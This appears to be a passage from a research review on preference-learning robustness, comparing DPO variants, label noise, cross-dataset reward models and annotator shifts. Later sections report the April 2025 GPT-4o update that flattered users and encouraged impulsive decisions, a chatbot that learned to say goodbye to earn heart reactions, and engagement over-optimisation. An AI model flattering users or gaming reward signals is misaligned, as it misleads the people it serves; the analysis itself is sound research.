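Tuning may account for some of this. Jian and Yang chose TPO's settings from a grid of up to 640 combinations, while plain DPO has none of these settings. However, they chose them on unshifted validation data, so the tuning used no information about the tests.

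The preference change was also milder than it sounds. With the smallest Qwen model, DPO's accuracy fell only from 86.9 to 82.9 per cent when anger replaced fear as the dominant emotion. If the policy still agreed with the old rule on about 87 per cent of the new test pairs, the two rules disagreed on at most 30 per cent of them. Fearful and angry completions may both have scored well against cheerful ones.

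The component designed for changed labels contributed little on its own. Under the preference change, this component raised the smallest Qwen model's accuracy by 0.4 points over DPO, while the component that perturbs prompts raised accuracy by 2.1 points. On the smaller Llama model, each component added half a point or less. The prompt component may work as a general regulariser.

Group reweighting had mixed results. When the group shares changed, it improved average accuracy over DPO by 1.2 points on the smallest Qwen model and 0.4 on the smaller Llama. But the Qwen model lost 2.0 points when the shares stayed the same, and worst-group accuracy hardly improved on either model. The groups were clusters of similar text rather than people with different preferences, so the result is weak evidence about whether reweighting protects a minority of users.

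The same benchmark also tested WDPO independently. On the smallest Qwen model, WDPO scored 2.0 points below DPO without a shift and 0.9 to 1.9 points above it under the four shifts. On the smaller Llama model, WDPO did no better than DPO in any condition and scored 1.6 points below it under the preference change. Dr. DPO, which gives more weight to the majority instead of hedging against it, scored 4.0 points below DPO in that condition.

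### Random label errors

Im and Li measured how annotator mistakes affect ordinary objectives. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with DPO, IPO and SLiC on Anthropic's evaluation datasets, in which the correct answer depends on whether a statement expresses a certain behaviour. They randomly flipped 0 to 50 per cent of the training labels, in steps of 5 percentage points, and averaged ten runs at each level.

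As more labels were flipped, accuracy declined slowly at first, then more steeply, and approached 50 per cent when half the labels were wrong. The shape of the decline depended on how far apart the model's internal representations of the two kinds of statement were. Accuracy began to fall at a lower flip rate for statements about removing safety precautions, where the average representations differed by only 5.1, than for statements about "acausal trades", where they differed by 18.3.

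The results also depended on the model. An instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model separated both kinds of statement more widely and withstood noise better, while a 3-billion-parameter model did worse on both. Developers could measure this separation before training to judge how much label noise they can tolerate. But classifying short statements is easier than comparing open-ended answers, so the tolerable noise rate may be lower for a chat model.

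These experiments did not include methods designed for noise. Jian and Yang tested some of these methods on the smaller Llama model by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in 10 to 40 per cent of the emotion pairs and keeping the test labels clean. When they picked the pairs at random, Chowdhury and colleagues' noise-corrected DPO was the most accurate, even though its assumed flip rate could not exceed 20 per cent. TPO generally did better than DPO and about as well as Dr. DPO.

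The ranking changed when Jian and Yang swapped the labels on the pairs with the largest reward gaps, where the annotator's preference was clearest. Dr. DPO did well at low swap rates because the few swapped pairs fit noticeably worse than the rest, so it gave them less weight. At high rates, TPO overtook all the other methods. In both tests, Jian and Yang chose each method's settings using clean validation labels, which a developer with a noisy dataset might not have.

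### Why independent errors are easier to survive

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, with 1,000 on each of ten subjects, and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. If the errors are independent, each subject has about 100 wrong labels, and a model that generalises across similar pairs learns the right preference on all ten. If every error concerns cooking, the overall error rate is the same, but all 1,000 cooking labels are wrong and the model learns to prefer the worse answer on that subject.

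Independent errors cancel because they are unrelated to the content. Even at a flip rate of 40 per cent, a subject with 1,000 pairs has an expected 600 correct labels. The standard deviation is about 15, so a wrong majority would be more than six standard deviations from the mean. A systematic difference, however, gives the wrong labels a common pattern, which training is designed to find.

The overall error rate does not reliably predict how much label noise harms the model. Im and Li suggest that their theorem also covers records with different flip probabilities if one uses the average probability, but this holds only when those probabilities are unrelated to the content. In their set-up, half the prompts call for one answer and half for a second. If annotators flip 80 per cent of the labels on the first half and none on the other, the average rate is only 40 per cent, but most labels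 on both halves favour the second answer. The model will then get the first half wrong however much data it has.

Im and Li expect worse results when an adversary chooses which labels to corrupt, because the worst choice of labels can do more harm than a random one. Even without an adversary, differences between groups of people are more like adversarial corruption than random mistakes, because annotators with shared tastes disagree with users on the same kinds of pairs.

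### Comparing the tests

The table gives each robust method's gain over DPO in percentage points. The gains for Mandal and colleagues are at a radius of 0.8, those for Kim and colleagues are at a radius of 0.1 and evaluated with the reward model, and those for Jian and Yang are averages over four models.

| Study | What changed | Gain without shift | Gain with shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, emotion texts | Labelling rule | Negative | Positive under large shifts |
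| Mandal and colleagues | Whole dataset | 3.5 | 1.4 (HHH-Alignment), 2.4 (MT-Bench) |
| Kim and colleagues, UltraFeedback | Labelling rule | −2.6 | −1.2 (α = 0.3), 2.3 (α = 0.6) |
| Jian and Yang | Group shares | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Jian and Yang | Prompts | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Jian and Yang | Labelling rule | 2.1 | 3.7 |

Most of these experiments used shifts that the tested method already allowed for. Kim and colleagues altered only label probabilities, which are all that DPO-PRO's adversary can change. Jian and Yang built their three shifts to match TPO's three components, although choosing the best and worst completions under a new reward probably also changed the response pairs, which TPO's uncertainty set keeps fixed. Such tests show whether a method handles the problem it was designed for, but real annotators and users may differ in ways that its uncertainty set does not include.

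Only Mandal and colleagues tested on independently collected preference datasets, but theirs is also the clearest case of choosing the best radius from results on shifted test data. Kim and colleagues report results for three radii, but the best one depended on the noise level, which a developer would not know. The TPO results are the most trustworthy in this respect because Jian and Yang fixed the settings before any shift.

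The studies also measure success differently. Xu et al. and Kim et al. scored text that the trained policies wrote, while Jian and Yang and Im and Li measured how well the policy ranked existing response pairs. A policy can rank such pairs correctly while moving probability to bad responses outside the data, so the ranking gains are evidence about changed annotations, groups and prompts, but not about response shift.

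## Tests across real preference datasets and a case from deployment

In most of the tests so far, an experimenter chose how the annotations would change. Datasets collected by different groups differ in less controlled ways. A reward model tested on a dataset it was not trained on scores, on average, about 5 percentage points lower than a model trained on that dataset. Few studies change only the annotators, and their results are mixed. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT flatter its users, followed a change in who supplied the feedback, but OpenAI made several other changes at the same time.

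### What it costs to move to another dataset

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 reward models on each dataset's labels, then tested every model on all three datasets in its category.

The Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 ranked 79.3 per cent of held-out HelpSteer3 pairs correctly, but only 61.0 per cent of pairs from Anthropic Helpful. The shift explains only part of this 18.3-point drop, because Anthropic Helpful is harder to predict. Even a model trained on it reaches only 72.6 per cent. The harder test therefore accounts for 6.7 points of the drop, and training on HelpSteer3 instead of Anthropic Helpful accounts for the other 11.6.

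The table gives this drop in accuracy for every pair of datasets, in percentage points. It is the accuracy of the model trained on the test dataset minus the accuracy of the model trained on the other dataset, calculated from unrounded figures.

| Trained on | Tested on | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | 11.7 | 12.9 |
| HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | 3.8 | 5.6 |
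| Anthropic Helpful | HelpSteer3 | 11.6 | 13.9 |
| Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| UltraFeedback | HelpSteer3 | 8.1 | 9.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| Anthropic Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | −3.4 | −5.2 |
| Anthropic Harmless | RAIL | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Anthropic Harmless | 7.7 | 8.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RAIL | 9.9 | 10.5 |
| RAIL | Anthropic Harmless | 2.3 | 3.1 |
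| RAIL | PKU-SafeRLHF | −7.2 | −7.3 |

The average is 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. The helpfulness figure is larger than the few points that robust objectives usually gain over DPO under shift.

The negative values are strange, because a model trained on RAIL ranked PKU-SafeRLHF's test pairs about 7 points better than one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself, although RAIL has less than a third as many training pairs. PKU-SafeRLHF's training labels must be a poor guide to its own test labels, at least for these models. The drops in the table therefore depend on the quality of the test dataset's training labels as well as on the shift. Leaving out the four cases tested on PKU-SafeRLHF raises the harmlessness average to 5.9 points.

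These figures do not isolate annotation shift, because the datasets also differ in their text. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and HelpSteer3's prompts are more than three times as long. The labels also come from different sources. Anthropic's annotators chose between two responses, several people graded each HelpSteer3 pair, and UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's ratings. Anthropic Harmless and RAIL have prompts and responses of similar length but different labelling criteria, and the loss in performance from moving between them is fairly small. The text may therefore matter more than the labelling rule, but length is only a crude measure of similarity.

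### Keeping representations near the pretrained ones

Le and colleagues propose a remedy called representation anchoring. They suspect that fine-tuning on one dataset overwrites general features, learned in pretraining, that would help with other datasets. Their method keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and penalises the reward model for moving its internal representations away from that copy's:

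L = L_pref + λ · [ D(y₁) + D(y₂) ]

L_pref is the preference loss. D(y) is the average squared difference between the two models' final-layer representations of the tokens in response y. The penalty resembles the KL penalty on a policy but acts on the reward model's internal state. Training takes about 14 per cent longer, and scoring responses requires no extra computation.

One test of anchoring used weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a small model learns from the true labels and then labels new pairs for a larger one. Here, 8-billion-parameter models learned from labels given by models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Anchoring improved accuracy on 17 of the 24 transfers to another dataset, and the average gain across all 24 was 0.9 percentage points. The largest gain was in the Llama model's transfer from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, where accuracy rose from 54.4 to 61.2 per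 cent.

With Qwen, the same move instead lowered accuracy from 59.4 to 56.8 per cent, below that of the small teacher. Changing the strength of the penalty or the layer it applied to did not fix this. On one of two transfers from HelpSteer3, a simpler penalty on changes to the model's weights also did better than anchoring, though it did much worse on the other.

The average gain from anchoring probably has little to do with the loss caused by shift. Without anchoring, the large models scored 1.15 points lower on other datasets when trained on the teacher's labels than when trained on the true ones. Anchoring cut this gap to 0.23 points. It removed most of the loss caused by a poor teacher, but not the 5.2-point drop that occurs even with true labels. Le and colleagues did not anchor a model trained on true labels, which would be the direct test for a developer with human annotations.

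They also did not train a policy. As a first step towards that, they had the Llama reward models pick the best of four responses to UltraFeedback prompts, where random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Anchoring raised the share of correct picks from 45.2 to 48.9 per cent for models trained on HelpSteer3, and from 44.2 to 45.2 per cent for those trained on Anthropic Helpful. Choosing among four existing responses puts very little optimisation pressure on a reward model, and accuracy on recorded pairs is a poor predictor of the policy that training would produce.

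### Reversed preferences without new annotators

A reward model can lose accuracy on new text even if everyone still agrees which response is better. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests this by rewording responses. The procedure finds the words that most affect the reward model's scores and uses GPT-4o to replace them without changing the meaning. It repeats this up to 15 times, stopping if the reward model reverses its preference.

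Rewording reversed the rankings of 31 to 53 per cent of the pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data that four reward models had first ranked correctly. Adding a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one reversed 27 to 76 per cent. The procedure searches for reversals, so these rates show that such wordings exist for many pairs, not how often ordinary users would meet one. However, optimisation also searches for high scores, so a policy in training may find wordings that are rare in ordinary text.

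Before any rewording in Le and colleagues' study, a leading public reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B matched only 61.9 per cent of the harmlessness labels. Their own Llama model of the same size, trained on the harmlessness dataset, matched 72.5 per cent. A general-purpose reward model that does well on public benchmarks can therefore still match a particular group of annotators rather badly.

### Changing only the annotators

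Some datasets seem to record opposite preferences. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scores how well a trait of a response predicts which response people choose. The score is positive when people favour the trait and negative when they avoid it. Agreeing with a user who is factually wrong scored −0.36 in the MultiPref dataset and +0.29 in data from Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. Refusing to answer scored +0.18 in MultiPref and −0.75 in Arena. The datasets also contain different prompts and responses, which may explain part of the contrast.

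Relabelling existing pairs avoids that problem. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) also found in *What's in My Human Feedback?* that Arena's users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. When the researchers changed the labels on the harmful examples, safety improved by 37 per cent without reducing general performance. The prompts and responses stayed the same, so the improvement came from the labels. However, the researchers had to decide which votes were wrong, and Arena's users might disagree.

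Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) come closest to a full test in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses from a shared pool of 1,761, all on gender-related topics. They then used DPO to train separate policies on different groups' ratings, with equal numbers of ratings from each group in a comparison, and repeated this with seven language models.

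Policies trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text than those trained on men's, by 0.035 on the study's scale. Policies trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and the difference between policies trained on White and Black raters' ratings was 0.046. Training on everyone's ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 and raised emotional awareness by 0.083. The differences between rater groups were therefore about a seventh the size of the overall effect on toxicity, but more than half the size of the overall effect on emotional awareness.

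In Ali and colleagues' tests, the method of combining ratings affected toxicity more than the choice of raters. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, taking the majority view reduced it by 0.158, and keeping only unanimous cases reduced it by 0.039. The last reduction was small partly because that method discarded the roughly 85 per cent of responses on which raters disagreed.

Two features of the design limit what the study can show about annotation shift. Each response had about three raters in total, so two groups often rated different responses. More importantly, GPT-4o mini scored all the policies. Conservatives never judged the policy trained on liberals' ratings, or vice versa, so the study shows that different annotators produce different policies, but not how much worse a policy seems to a group whose ratings it was not trained on.

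Changing the annotator can also make almost no difference. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used one language model to label answers to legal questions, then had three others relabel them by the same criteria. Relabelling kept 91.7 per cent of the preferences and reversed only 1.2 per cent. Explicit criteria such as faithfulness and completeness leave less room for taste, but the models may also have agreed because they make the same mistakes.

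People also contradict their own earlier choices, and comparisons between groups have to allow for this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time. If each person has a fixed preference and reports it correctly with the same probability each time, that probability is about 80 per cent, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people with identical preferences would then also agree only 68 per cent of the time. Disagreement at that level can be random noise, which does fairly little harm to training, and only disagreement beyond it is evidence of different preferences.

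### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that its responses favoured pleasing users over giving good advice. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mixture of reward signals, and that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and notes that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable responses. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it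 had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A modest change in weights can reverse what a model learns. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the user signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. With weights of 0.7 on the main signal and 0.3 on the user signal, the honest answer leads by 0.1, and exact optimisation at β = 0.1 multiplies its odds over the flattering answer by 2.7. If the weights shift to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and the same optimisation divides those odds by 7.4.

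Before release, a small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it, and OpenAI's offline evaluations showed no problems. But none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user test could miss flattery because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that now helped to train the model. If people reward flattery in the moment, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in both training and the user test. The experts applied a different standard, so their doubts provided information missing from the user data. Replacing annotators with real users does not remove annotation shift, since a user's reaction to one message can differ from their later judgment of the advice.

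It is unclear how much of the sycophancy in this case came from the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. The company did not publish a version trained without the new signal, or any measurements of sycophancy. It is also unclear whether the model exploited errors in a learned score or accurately learned what users reward. GPT-4o generated new responses during training, so its failure is not direct evidence about DPO on a fixed dataset.

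### Varying the weight on user feedback

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta ran something close to the missing experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a reward model to predict which chatbot messages would receive a heart emoji. Users gave hearts to about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on this reward. All three also learned from reward models for helpfulness and safety, and each answered at least a million prompts from real users.

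| Weight on heart reactions | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The first increase in heart reactions is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 19 per cent, but the second is clear. The models became more cheerful. They also learned to end conversations, because users often give a heart to a friendly goodbye. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye in every message, even when the user had typed only gibberish.

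There was no over-optimisation on heart reactions, since the real reactions rose along with the predicted ones. The harm appears only in the helpfulness score, which came from a reward model trained on expert annotators' choices. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about changing the source of feedback. It supports OpenAI's explanation that user ratings can pull a model away from other goals, although Han and colleagues measured cheerfulness and goodbyes, not sycophancy.

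A failure in the development of another chatbot looks more like over-optimisation. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for social chat, trained partly by reinforcement learning to increase engagement. For version 12, the reward model scored the new responses higher than the previous version's on 70.7 per cent of prompts from users, well above the usual 50 to 65 per cent. On prompts from internal testers, it scored them higher only 43.7 per cent of the time. In a live test, the share of users who engaged barely changed, and engagement per active user fell by 2.9 per cent.

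The developers now aim to keep the reward model's win rate below 65 per cent and treat a large gap between the two sets of prompts as a warning. Neither check requires a gold reward. However, the limit is based on a handful of releases of one product, and engagement is a doubtful measure of quality because a model that flatters its users might score well on it.
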